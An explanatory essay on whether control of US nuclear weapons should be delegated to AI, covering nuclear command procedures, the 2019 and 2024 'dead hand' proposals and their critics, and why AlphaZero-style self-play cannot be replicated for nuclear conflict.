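# Delegating control of nuclear weapons to AI, and the lack of repeated trials to learn from

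## How nuclear forces are commanded and what could be delegated

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, people, procedures and links a state uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and send orders to its nuclear forces. Machines already do some of this work. Advances in artificial intelligence have reopened the Cold War question of whether they should do more of it, and whether a machine should ever choose or order a nuclear strike. In 2019 two American deterrence specialists proposed an AI-based system that could do both. They acknowledged that AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered the board game Go, learned by playing millions of games against itself, and that nuclear conflict offers no comparable practice. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so there is no record of attempts, results and corrections from which a machine or a general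 could learn the job.

The tasks a machine might take over depend on what people do now. The American system is the most convenient example because its outline is public, although many of its details are secret.

### What the system has to do

*The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) defines deterrence as preventing an attack by ensuring that any aggressor would face retaliation it would find unacceptable. The threat works only if the victim can still retaliate after absorbing the attack, which strategists call a second-strike capability. The United States spreads its weapons over missiles in silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. The submarines are the hardest to find, so they are the most likely to survive. But a submarine can deter an attack only if orders can reach it, so many officials count NC3 as another leg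 of the nuclear force, alongside the silos, submarines, and bombers.

Nuclear command systems must meet two conflicting demands. Weapons must always work when the president orders their use, whatever the enemy has destroyed, and they must never go off without that order or by accident. Most arguments for delegating more to machines appeal to the "always" demand, because machines are fast and might still work after the leadership is killed. Most objections appeal to the "never" demand, though it can also support delegation, since better processing of warning data could prevent a mistaken launch.

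The nuclear command system grew by additions over about seventy years, and nobody designed it as a whole. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, repeats an estimate that it consists of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

The president alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons. The National Security Council first wrote this rule down in 1948, according to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a history of launch authority from the Federation of American Scientists. The president may ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule him, as the Congressional Research Service explains, though officers have a duty to obey only lawful orders.

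Accounts differ on the secretary of defense's role in a nuclear launch order. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* says the secretary or another official generally verifies that the order came from the president. Hays, in *On the Precipice* (2026), treats the president and the secretary as holding the authority together. Blair, in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018), denies that the secretary confirms anything. He traces the belief to an old official phrase, "national command authorities", which covered both offices. The Pentagon's 2024 report on nuclear employment names the president as the sole authority, which favours Blair's reading.

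### One warning, from satellite to silo

The president and military planners make much of the decision years before any crisis. The president issues guidance on what nuclear forces should achieve if deterrence fails. Planners turn that guidance into targets and then into strike options, and lawyers check the options during this process. The options go into a "Black Book" that always stays near the president. Planners keep revising the options as targets change. If Russia dismantles some silos, for example, planners remove them from the target list.

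If a missile rises from a silo in Russia, infrared sensors on American satellites pick up the heat of its engines almost at once (Knight-Boyle) or within minutes of liftoff (Cortino and Murphy). Ground stations process the signal and pass it to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, Strategic Command in Nebraska, and a command centre in the Pentagon. Radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain track the missile as it coasts through the middle of its flight.

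The Pentagon wants evidence from two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, which it calls "dual phenomenology". Sunlight glinting off a cloud might fool a heat sensor, but it shouldn't also produce a radar echo on a path towards North America. This protection depends entirely on the two sources being independent, so anything they share, such as a faulty computer, can remove it.

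By Blair's account, warning crews have three minutes from the first sensor reports to give a preliminary judgement on whether North America is under attack. If their confidence is high enough, a series of conference calls begins. Hays describes early calls to assess the data, a missile attack conference as the evidence of an attack strengthens, and a final conference to oversee the sending of orders. Normally, increasingly senior people join the calls before the president does. In a massive surprise attack, the officers on duty would probably bring him in immediately. Blair reports exercises and real incidents in which no key advisers joined the call, leaving the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

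That commander briefs the president on the options, which in some high-threat cases takes as little as 30 seconds. The president picks one from the book, which a military aide carries in a briefcase known as the "football". He could ask for a new option, but Blair estimates that preparing one would take hours or days. After choosing, he proves his identity with a code from a card known as the "biscuit".

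The Pentagon command centre turns the president's choice into a short coded message that gives the war plan, the start time, a code to unlock the weapons, and a second code that launch crews compare with one in their safes. No crew member can act alone. Silo crews could launch as many as 400 missiles less than five minutes after the order, and submarines could begin firing after about 15 minutes. Bombers need about eight hours, and commanders can recall them, but nobody can recall or disable a silo-based missile after launch.

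### How much time there is

Some of these times are more certain than others. A missile from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine close to American shores might take half that. These are round numbers, but distance and missile speed keep them within fairly narrow limits. It is less certain that the president would have less than 10 minutes to take in the information, review his options and decide. The Congressional Research Service attributes that figure to "some analysts", who subtract the other steps from the flight time. Blair's figure is six minutes or less in some high-threat situations. He co-founded a movement to abolish nuclear weapons and was arguing for reform, but this figure is consistent with his others. If a submarine missile arrives in 15 minutes, the assessment takes three and launching the silo missiles takes five,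 then seven remain for gathering the advisers, briefing the president and deciding. The same calculation for a missile from Russia leaves 22 minutes, minus the time needed to detect the launch and move the president somewhere safe. These are planning figures, because no president has had to do this under a real attack.

The deadline applies only if the United States chooses to fire before the incoming warheads land, a practice known as launch on warning. Hays describes two alternatives. The United States could wait for the first nuclear detonations before firing, or it could ride out the whole attack and then respond with whatever forces remain. Hays calls the first alternative "launch under attack", but other writers use that phrase for firing before the warheads arrive. American plans contain elements of all three options, and the government deliberately leaves its intentions vague.

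Critics think the vagueness hides a strong bias toward launching. General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, said that in practice the system was "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Blair reports that exercises still included this pressure in 2018, and he wanted to abolish both launch on warning and the silo missiles. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, defenders of the current posture reply that the country has forces able to survive an attack and that a president is not obliged to launch at once. Some add that a president and his advisers would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack.

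A state that is content to wait has much less need of a machine that decides in seconds. But waiting doesn't remove the risk that the first warheads will kill the president or cut his links to the submarines, and that risk alone can support a case for automation.

### Five degrees of delegation

Presidents have delegated nuclear decisions to officers before. Eisenhower gave commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in a major attack if they had no time or way to reach him. In 1961 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned that a subordinate facing a large Russian military action could start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative if he couldn't reach the president. Later administrations cut back the practice, and none of it remained after the Cold War. A former head of Strategic Command told Knight-Boyle that the risks had come to outweigh the benefits.

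Delegation to a machine means giving it a step in the chain that a person would otherwise perform. It comes in degrees:

1. Processing sensor data. The machine filters raw signals and flags what looks like a missile. American systems have done this since the 1950s, when the SAGE air defence network used large computers to turn radar returns into aircraft tracks. By the 1970s satellites were picking out missile plumes automatically by their infrared signature.
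2. Recommending options. The machine proposes or ranks courses of action and a person chooses. Hays imagines something like a wargame running in near real time, which would simulate how an adversary might react to each American move.
3. Matching an attack to a response chosen in advance. People decide beforehand which response goes with which kind of attack. In the crisis the machine works out which kind this is and reads off the answer, and people still have to carry it out. The nearest precedent had officers in the machine's place. Between 1957 and 1968 standing orders codenamed "Furtherance" called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States.
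4. Executing that response automatically. Here nobody has to act between the sensor and the launch. The Soviet Perimeter system, a "dead hand" meant to ensure retaliation after the leadership was gone, is the example people usually reach for. The 2019 proposal belongs here too, since its AI-based system would have worked from response decisions fixed in advance.
5. Open-ended judgement by a system that learns. Nobody has written the answer down. The system assesses a situation that its designers may never have imagined and picks a response using what it learned in training. AlphaGo Zero picks its moves in Go this way, but no state is known to have fielded a nuclear counterpart.

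The Furtherance orders show what can go wrong with a response chosen in advance, even when people carry it out. Whoever writes such a plan has to foresee the case that arises. In October 1968 every adviser at a meeting with President Johnson recommended substantially revising the orders. One of the changes was an instruction to answer a conventional attack with conventional forces only. A president can notice that an attack doesn't fit the plan, but a lookup table covers only the cases someone thought to include.

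### Written rules and learned models

A second distinction, which applies at each of the five degrees, is between hand-written rules and learned models. Engineers can write a rule that raises an alert if a heat signature passes a threshold and lasts a set number of seconds. Expert systems, which imitate a specialist's reasoning within a narrow field, are usually more elaborate sets of such rules. An engineer can read the rules, argue about them and test them one at a time. A learned model has no such list of rules. Its designers adjust its internal numbers until its outputs fit many examples. Its behaviour therefore depends on which examples they used, and nobody can tell what it will do with a new one just by reading the numbers.

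Automation and AI have been integral to nuclear operations for decades, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025). In the same month, the retired general Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. These claims appear to conflict, but they can both be right if the first refers mainly to older automation and the second to modern learned models.

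It also shows that a learning system has less and less real experience to learn from further down the list of five. Warning crews see real launches every day, most of them missile tests or space launches, and soon find out whether each one was a threat. A model that sorts heat signatures can therefore learn from many real cases with known answers, although none of them is a mass attack by an enemy trying to deceive the sensors. A model that chooses a nuclear response has no real cases to learn from.

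### Where the human stands

Discussions of control usually classify systems by a person's position relative to "the loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person authorises it. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, it needs no approval and nobody is in a position to intervene. Missile flight times leave little time for a person on the loop to step in. An officer who had to veto a launch while a submarine-launched missile was approaching would have a few minutes at most and the same evidence as the machine, and the launch would go ahead unless he stopped it.

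American policy since 2022 promises a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision. The policy requires a person to act but doesn't specify how much thought they must give the decision, so a president with six minutes and one highlighted recommendation would still count as in the loop. Blair describes today's procedure, which has people at every step, as close to the rote performance of a script. Hays warns that nominal oversight often fails because of time pressure and the habit of trusting the machine.

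There is little public dispute about keeping humans in control of launches. Shanahan sees a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or executing a launch, and Hays reports that most analysts would keep AI out of both. The 2019 proposal is an exception. Few people object to software that schedules antenna maintenance, either. The main disagreement is over using learned models for warning and for advising leaders. Hays thinks well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and so give leaders more time to confer. Shanahan worries about models outside the nuclear system, in intelligence analysis or conventional surveillance, whose errors could shape what a president believes is happening without anyone in the room knowing that a model was involved.

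## The proposal for an automated American response, and the replies

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) published *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* on 16 August in an online magazine for national security specialists. They borrowed the nickname of the Soviet retaliation system and argued that the United States might need an automated system of its own. Both had recently designed courses on nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) for the Air Force. Critics attacked their conclusion almost at once. Some of its premises are much stronger than others, and the replies do not refute all of them.

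### An argument by elimination

Warning time shrank from hours to minutes when missiles joined the Soviet bombers of the 1950s. Lowther and McGiffin expect new Russian and Chinese weapons to cut it again. A RAND engineer they quote estimates that a hypersonic cruise missile, which is powered throughout its flight and travels at around five times the speed of sound, would take perhaps six minutes from launch to impact. Cruise missiles can also be hard to detect because they can fly close to the ground. They can arrive from several directions at once, and one Russian firm sells a launcher that looks like an ordinary shipping container. A hypersonic glide vehicle is launched on a ballistic missile, then glides and turns through the atmosphere, so the defender may not learn its target until the last seconds. Lowther and McGiffin call the combined effect of these weapons "attack-time compression".

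They then add the premise that deterrence works only if the adversary believes it can't destroy the United States in a surprise attack, prevent retaliation, or cut American leaders off from their forces. If the president no longer has time to detect an attack, decide how to respond, and send an order, an adversary might stop believing this and risk an attack.

Lowther and McGiffin see three ways out that don't involve AI, and they attach a heavy price to each:

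- **A stronger second strike.** The United States would plan to absorb an attack and then answer it, which might mean moving land-based missiles onto roads and railways. It would have to accept the deaths of many Americans, the possible loss of its leaders and damage to its arsenal. It would also have to tear up a modernisation plan that already had an expected cost of $494 billion over ten years.
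- **Pre-emption.** Better intelligence would reveal an adversary's preparations, and the United States would strike first once an attack looked imminent. Lowther and McGiffin call this contrary to American values, though perhaps preferable to the destruction of American society.
- **Equal danger.** American missiles near the adversary's borders and coasts would leave its leaders just as little time, in the hope that shared fear would push both sides into arms control. If one nuclear power refused to take part, the result would be a race.

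So they propose a fourth option. The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack, and an AI-based system would then detect the attack, pick the response and direct the forces. They hedge this more than their title suggests. They write that the United States "may need" such a system, acknowledge that AI's failures are "numerous", and say that whether anyone builds it is not their main concern. They are firm only in claiming that the current modernisation plan doesn't solve the time problem.

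Lowther and McGiffin's argument depends on listing the right options and judging the drawbacks of each correctly. Their critics denied that time is running out, and also argued that one of the rejected options has fewer drawbacks than Lowther and McGiffin think.

### Whether the new weapons change the timetable

O'Brien (2019), an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, replied on 11 September in *Whither Skynet*, which went through the Russian arsenal weapon by weapon. The Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile over a long flight, so it arrives later. The president might not know where the vehicles will land, but he would probably know how many are coming. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, can threaten ports and coastal cities but not Strategic Command in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a danger, but the Soviet Union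 could have posed the same danger with dozens of submarines during the Cold War. Russia says the new weapons are meant to get past American missile defences, which doesn't require surprise.

O'Brien is more convincing about when a glide vehicle would arrive than about when the United States could be sure it was coming. The vehicle flies lower than a ballistic warhead, so the curve of the earth hides it from ground radars for longer. Satellites would still detect the launch, but the Pentagon also wants radar confirmation as a second, independent source. That confirmation would come later, and the United States would spend some of the extra flight time waiting for it.

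An attack by a missile that arrives in six minutes is the strongest case for Lowther and McGiffin's argument, but it doesn't quite support the automated response they propose. At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers roughly 600 kilometres in six minutes. It would have to be launched from a ship or submarine near the coast, and from there it could reach Washington but not the silo fields of Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming. Its likely victim is the president, and the land-based missiles would survive the attack, so firing them faster would gain little. The country would lack someone with the authority and the means to give an order.

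That problem is whether command would survive an attack, and Lowther (2019) came close to restating the case in those terms in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*. He worries that the peacetime network (the "thick line") and the tougher network meant to outlast an attack (the "thin line") could both fail before leaders finish deciding. Having many submarines at sea doesn't solve this, because they still need to receive orders.

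### Waiting, and who gives the order

Critics thought Lowther and McGiffin had misjudged the first option. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Field (2019), for *Strangelove redux*, that a country with secure second-strike forces can absorb some changes in the speed of attack because it can always retaliate. Field gives the counterargument that a second strike happens only after somebody has already carried out a first.

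Lowther and McGiffin are right that waiting to retaliate would mean terrible losses, but a fast response would not prevent them. Launching on warning stops none of the warheads already in flight, and the people under them die whether the American missiles leave in four minutes or four hours. A quick launch saves the silo missiles, which the attack might otherwise destroy. Their own proposal would therefore involve the same terrible losses, unless automation deterred an attack that the submarines would not have deterred. They believe it might, but they offer no evidence that an adversary thinks this way, and it is hard to see what the evidence would be.

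The other two options look worse than Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged. Pre-emption needs reliable signs that an attack is coming, and Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future* that there are no data on what those signs would be. A state preparing to strike first might look the same as one preparing to be struck. Horowitz and his colleagues also argue that states which fear for their ability to retaliate will tolerate riskier automation. By that reasoning, creating equal danger by shortening Russia's decision time would give Moscow the same reasons to automate that Lowther and McGiffin find persuasive for Washington.

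Admiral James Winnefeld, a former commander of NORAD and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed a way to delay retaliation that allows for the president's death. Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, calls this option "decide under attack". The president orders a response that submarines, bombers and any surviving silo missiles will carry out a few hours later. He cancels the order if the warning turns out to be false, since the command system will still be intact, but the forces carry it out if the attack is real and kills him.

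| | The president launches at once | The president does nothing | The president orders a delayed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack is real | The United States retaliates | Retaliation may never come if he dies | The United States retaliates even if he dies |
| The warning is false | Nuclear war by mistake | A close call | He cancels the order |

After watching many exercises, Winnefeld judged it very likely that a president would be unsure in the critical minutes. The plan fails badly only if three things coincide: a false warning, a presidential order, and the loss of either the whole command system or the president, with no successor available. He thinks the odds of that are minuscule. He also insists that the plan is not automatic, because a president has to give the order during the crisis.

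He does not account for an attack that kills the president before anyone warns him. O'Brien's cheaper suggestions would partly address this. The country could use mobile command posts, or make the next Air Force One able to refuel in the air, so that a president who gets aboard has extra hours to think. It could also send submarines to sea with a "letter of last resort", sealed instructions for a captain to open when there is no government left to ask. Like the AI proposal, such a letter would mean choosing a response in advance, but a captain could spend days making sure that the government had gone.

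### What the remark about Go concedes

Lowther and McGiffin raise the hardest technical objection to their own idea but deal with it in only a few sentences. They write that AlphaGo Zero learned through an iterative process, but "in nuclear conflict there is no iterative learning process". They infer that a "general" AI system that learns may be far harder to design than a "narrow" one that does limited analysis and decision-making. AI would then be most useful for helping people detect an attack and judge which planned option best fits criteria that programmers have set.

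Avoiding a system that needs practice nobody can supply is sensible, but a narrow system eases the shortage mainly in detection, which has real launches to learn from. Choosing a response stays hard even with handwritten rules, because the people writing them have never seen a nuclear war either. Horowitz and his co-authors make this point about warning systems, arguing that analysts can't write down the signs of a pre-emptive attack if they don't know what the signs are, and that rule-based systems often do badly in situations their rules don't cover. Whether simulated wars could make up for the missing experience is a separate question.

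O'Brien noticed another difference from Go, which would remain even with unlimited practice. Go players may hide their intentions, but both can see every stone on the board. Before a nuclear crisis, an adversary has a strong incentive to flood American sensors with misleading data. Once fighting starts, the satellites and communication links that carry the data are among the first targets, so the machine would have to make decisions while losing access to information.

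Of the 15 minutes before a submarine missile arrives, about seven are left for briefing the president and deciding. An AI that assessed the warning instantly would raise this to ten at most. Lowther and McGiffin say that such help would ease the pressure only "to a small degree", and that a president with six minutes or less would still face a fundamental problem. The assistant they consider feasible therefore doesn't solve the problem they started from, and a system that did solve it would have to decide without the president.

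Both sides say they want to give leaders more time. Pranay Vaddi, a former senior arms control official at the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* (2026) that the American system has always tried to maximise the president's decision time and the integrity of his information. Software that speeds up detection can serve that goal, but if it speeds up the decision instead, whoever is deciding loses the chance to notice that something is wrong. Shanahan judges that the risks of much faster nuclear timelines or less human involvement probably outweigh the benefits.

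### From a suggestion to a design

Shanahan, who was running the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center when the article came out, told a conference in September 2019 that he had read it. "My immediate answer is 'No. We do not,'" he said, according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019). He described himself as one of the strongest supporters of using AI elsewhere in the military.

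In his October reply, Lowther complained that critics had turned the article into a straw man. He said AI had been one option out of four and the title was meant to attract readers. He was right that the article was hedged. He also argued that sceptics hold AI to a standard of perfection that people don't meet, since people suffer from stress, groupthink and bias. He said the United States had avoided nuclear mistakes by putting layers of protection around fallible individuals, and an AI would need layers too. He added that AI's current limits might not last ten years, and that Russia and China would not share American scruples. He expected the sequence of detecting, deciding and directing to become "decide-detect-direct", with the decision made before the attack. This is the system his critics objected to, so his forecast weakens his claim that they attacked a straw man.

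The hedges had mostly gone by March 2024. Lowther and McGiffin (2024), in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, cite China's nuclear expansion, Russia's threats over Ukraine and the growth of North Korea's arsenal, and they set out how the system would work. Soon after an election the new president would sit down with advisers, go through a comprehensive set of attack scenarios and choose a response to each. The system would store the choices and could run in two modes:

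- In manual mode it processes warning data faster than today's system does. When an attack begins, it shows the president the stored option that comes closest to what he chose in peacetime, and he decides.
- In automatic mode it detects the incoming weapons, matches the strike to the closest stored option and authorises the response itself. A president could switch it on during a crisis and tell the adversary that he had, which would also make it a tool of coercion.

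Lowther and McGiffin oppose using general AI for any part of their proposed system. Learned algorithms would do separate, limited jobs, such as judging whether a heat signature comes from a missile, and the existing system already collects plenty of data to train them. They base the design on a Naval Postgraduate School architecture for unmanned vessels, in which AI helps interpret sensor data and people plan the top-level decisions in advance.

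### Answers chosen before the question

The best part of the 2024 version, having the president make his choices in advance, has little to do with AI. The military rehearses nuclear war regularly, but the president doesn't take part, so he would first face the decision under extreme pressure. Choices he made over several calm days with advisers might well be better. Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, describes a system that already channels decisions towards pre-programmed plans and could leave the president "the steamrolled party". A president who had thought about the plans beforehand would be an improvement. But he could hold the same discussions with advisers, join the exercises and carry the results on paper without automating the response.

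A machine can pick the closest stored scenario only if someone has defined how to measure the distance between attacks. Suppose the president has chosen responses to 300 missiles aimed at the silos and to one missile aimed at a city. A submarine of unknown nationality then launches three missiles towards a radar station in Alaska. This attack resembles the one on the city in number of missiles, but the one on the silos in type of target. The designers decided which feature counts for more, perhaps years earlier, and the president may never have heard of that decision. The machine would also find a closest scenario even if none of the stored ones were much like the actual attack.

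It would help if the system referred any attack too unlike its scenarios to a person. That works in manual mode, because the president is there. But automatic mode has to work when the president is dead or out of reach, so these cases would go to whichever officers are left, who would lack the president's authority and might lack communications. In attacks that fit no plan, a person would also most want to know things that sensors don't measure, such as whether the other government has just telephoned to say that the launch was an accident. The Furtherance orders of the 1960s had the same weakness.

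Lowther and McGiffin say that their design avoids giving AI decision-making authority. This is fair for manual mode. In automatic mode, the president has chosen the response to each scenario, but the machine decides whether an attack is happening and which scenario it fits. A false alarm is a mistake about whether an attack is happening.

### Three algorithms that must agree

To guard against such mistakes, Lowther and McGiffin would have several algorithms of different design perform each function, and the system would pass an assessment on only if all of them agreed. Any disagreement would bring in a person. They compare this to the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model of accidents, in which every layer of defence has holes, but an error gets through only if the holes in all the layers line up.

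How much protection this gives depends on why the algorithms fail. If three algorithms each make one error in 1,000 assessments and their errors are independent, all three err together once in a billion assessments. But if 1% of each algorithm's errors come from a cause that affects all three at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure, that cause alone produces a joint error once in 100,000 assessments. If *p* is the error rate of each algorithm and *c* is the fraction of errors with a shared cause, the joint error rate is *cp* + ((1 − *c*)*p*)³. In this example, the first term is much larger than the second.

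A steady workload makes the difference easier to see. The table assumes ten assessments a day for 30 years, about 110,000 in all.

| Share of each algorithm's errors with a common cause | Rate at which all three err together | Expected joint errors in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1 million | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 11 |

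These numbers are invented for illustration, and a joint error would cause a launch only if it were a false alarm, occurred in automatic mode, and no other safeguard stopped it. But the pattern doesn't depend on the numbers. Adding a fourth or fifth algorithm makes independent errors even rarer but doesn't reduce the shared ones.

Algorithms of different design may still make the same error if they learned from the same recorded launches and simulated attacks, because they would all lack the same experience. They may also receive the same corrupted input. In November 1979 someone inadvertently fed a test scenario of a Soviet attack into an American warning system, and any number of algorithms reading that feed could have agreed that the attack was real. Officers found the error by checking a separate radar system, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. Lowther and McGiffin want to keep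 the rule that infrared and radar must both confirm an attack, which makes the checks more independent than adding algorithms would. The rule helps establish whether missiles are coming, but there is no second physical signal for checking the later step of matching the attack to a response.

Reiner and Wehsener had already asked, in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control* (2019), what happens to that rule as learned models spread. They favour exploring AI in parts of NC3 but see no need for a dead hand. They identified 99 NC3 systems from public sources and, after interviewing specialists, judged about 39% of them plausible candidates for deep learning. The same share of 240 systems, the highest estimate of the total, would be more than 90. If two warning channels that look separate both depend on such models at lower levels, errors could accumulate as information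 moves up, and the channels might share a weakness that nobody tested for.

Requiring all three algorithms to agree also makes the system more likely to stall during a real attack. If each algorithm misses one real attack in 1,000, and their errors are mostly independent, then at least one of them fails to confirm the attack in about three cases out of 1,000, three times as often as a single algorithm would. The system then stops and waits for a person. That is reasonable for a country that fears false alarms more than missed attacks, but it weakens the guarantee of a system meant to ensure retaliation when nobody is left to ask.

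### Why Russia might choose differently

Horowitz and his co-authors argue that the case for automation is stronger for a state that doubts it could retaliate because it expects to lose its leaders or its weapons in a first strike. They count the United States among the states that feel secure, which gain some speed and precision from automation but take on new risks of accident.

Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, made the argument more bluntly on ChinaTalk. He said that removing people from the American decision would add substantial risk for minimal benefit, because the country has planned extensively for the loss of its leaders and expects its officers to obey a valid order. Russian leaders trust their chain of command less and fear decapitation more, so an automated system might suit them. On this view, a Russian dead hand is no reason to build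 an American one, because the United States doesn't have the weakness that the Russian system is meant to address.

The claim about Russia rests on outsiders' reading of what Russian leaders fear. The same distrust could also make leaders less willing to automate, since a ruler who doubts his officers has no obvious reason to trust the engineers who programmed the machine. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined than elected ones to hand over consequential decisions.

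The claim about the United States depends heavily on submarines staying hidden, but McGuire told the same interviewer that he is "profoundly worried" about AI's ability to pick a submarine's faint signal out of noisy data, and that the country can't count on hiding such large vessels over the next five to ten years. Vaddi doesn't think submarines will soon be easy to find, though he expects serious competition under the sea. If McGuire is right, the United States would join the states that doubt their second strike, and the simplest reply to Lowther and McGiffin, that the country can safely wait, would be much weaker.

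## What self-play has achieved and what it requires

Lowther and McGiffin conceded that nuclear conflict offers nothing like the practice that made AlphaGo Zero strong. How much this concession matters depends on what that practice involved, because some parts of it might have substitutes. Researchers have since tried self-play without several of those parts, and the results are mixed.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. DeepMind's earlier AlphaGo programs first learned from thousands of games between people, and one of them beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. AlphaGo Zero used no human games and started with random moves. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, report that after three days of playing itself, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. After 40 days it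 was stronger than the version that had beaten Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player.

### How the program trains itself

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search. The network, a learned model, takes the position on the board and produces a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of who will win. Its internal numbers start out random, so its first outputs are useless. Training then repeats four steps:

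1. The network proposes moves and forecasts the result.
2. The search tests those proposals. The program plays out hundreds of short continuations on an internal copy of the board, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has tried less often. It then counts how many continuations began with each move. A tempting move that loses stones three turns later attracts fewer of them, so the counts usually give better advice than the network's first proposal.
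3. The program picks a move using the counts, does the same for the other side, and carries on until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its proposals move closer to the search counts and its forecasts closer to the actual result.

The adjusted network guides the next round of searches. Each round improves the play slightly, so the network learns from better games. To guard against play getting worse, AlphaGo Zero used a new network to generate games only if that network won at least 55% of its test games against the best earlier one.

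Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write the fourth step as a formula. They give it for AlphaZero, a more general version of the same method that also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖²

- *l* is the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible.
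- *z* is the result of the game: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.
- *v* is the result that the network forecast from this position.
- **π** is the list of move probabilities that the search produced, and **p** is the network's own list. **π**ᵀ log **p** means multiplying each search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move, then adding up the products.
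- *θ* stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network, ‖*θ*‖² is the sum of their squares, and *c* is a constant that sets how much this last term matters.

Suppose the network forecasts 0.6, a likely win. If the program wins, the first term is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, and if it loses, the term is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56, so the penalty is much larger when a confident forecast is wrong. The second term penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and those from the search. If the search gives two moves probabilities of 80% and 20% and the network gives each 50%, the term is about 0.69. It falls to 0.50 once the network matches the search. The last term keeps the adjustable numbers small, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

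AlphaZero played 21 million games of Go in 34 hours on 5,000 specialised processors, and then beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days by 60 games to 40. It also played 44 million games of chess in nine hours. In a match against Stockfish, a champion chess program built on decades of human expertise, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

The same training method works for different games, but a program can't apply what it learned in one game to another. A network trained for shogi cannot play Go well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, and DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. A program trained to control nuclear weapons would need millions of games of its own.

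### What the training takes for granted

For the search in the second step, the program must be able to work out what each move leads to. Silver and colleagues list perfect knowledge of the rules among the few things they gave AlphaZero, which used the rules to simulate moves, recognise the end of a game and score it. Because the rules of Go stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected, AlphaGo Zero could also turn each position into eight training examples.

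A self-play program doesn't always need to be given all the rules. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learns to predict the consequences of its moves instead of looking them up during its search. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it excels at board games and also did better than earlier programs on Atari video games. But MuZero learned by playing the actual games and correcting its predictions when they were wrong. A government can't learn the "rules" of nuclear war that way, because it would have to fight nuclear wars repeatedly.

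Training also requires losses to be harmless. A program that plays both sides loses one side of every game, and its early games are nonsense. Better methods reduce the amount of practice needed. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) reports that KataGo, an open-source Go program, learned about 50 times more efficiently than ELF, an earlier program, measured by the computing used for practice games. Cutting AlphaZero's 21 million games of Go by the same factor would still leave 420,000.

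Using *z* in the formula also requires that everyone agree who won. Go players settle this by counting. Historians still argue about who came out ahead in the Cuban missile crisis, even though it ended without a war. Before training could start, designers of a nuclear system would have to put a number on a humiliating concession, a limited nuclear exchange and the loss of a city. The system would then learn to maximize its score based on those numbers, however arbitrary they were.

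The last requirement is an opponent who never tires and is always at the right level. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game and learns little about which moves were less bad. Playing against a copy of itself solves this for a program, because the copy improves at the same pace and the games stay close. Skill against a copy may not carry over to other opponents, but in Go there is a mathematical reason to expect that it does.

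### Why a copy is a good enough opponent in Go

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. Let *u*(*x*, *y*) be player A's average score when A uses strategy *x* and player B uses strategy *y*. B's average score is then −*u*(*x*, *y*). A pair of strategies (*x*\*, *y*\*) is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

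If B switches from *y*\* to any other strategy *y* while A stays with *x*\*, B can't gain, by the definition of an equilibrium, so −*u*(*x*\*, *y*) ≤ −*u*(*x*\*, *y*\*). Reversing the signs gives *u*(*x*\*, *y*) ≥ *u*(*x*\*, *y*\*), so A does at least as well as before. In a game that favours neither side, a player with an equilibrium strategy will therefore not lose on average to any opponent, even one he knows nothing about. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move with probability 1/3 is such a strategy.

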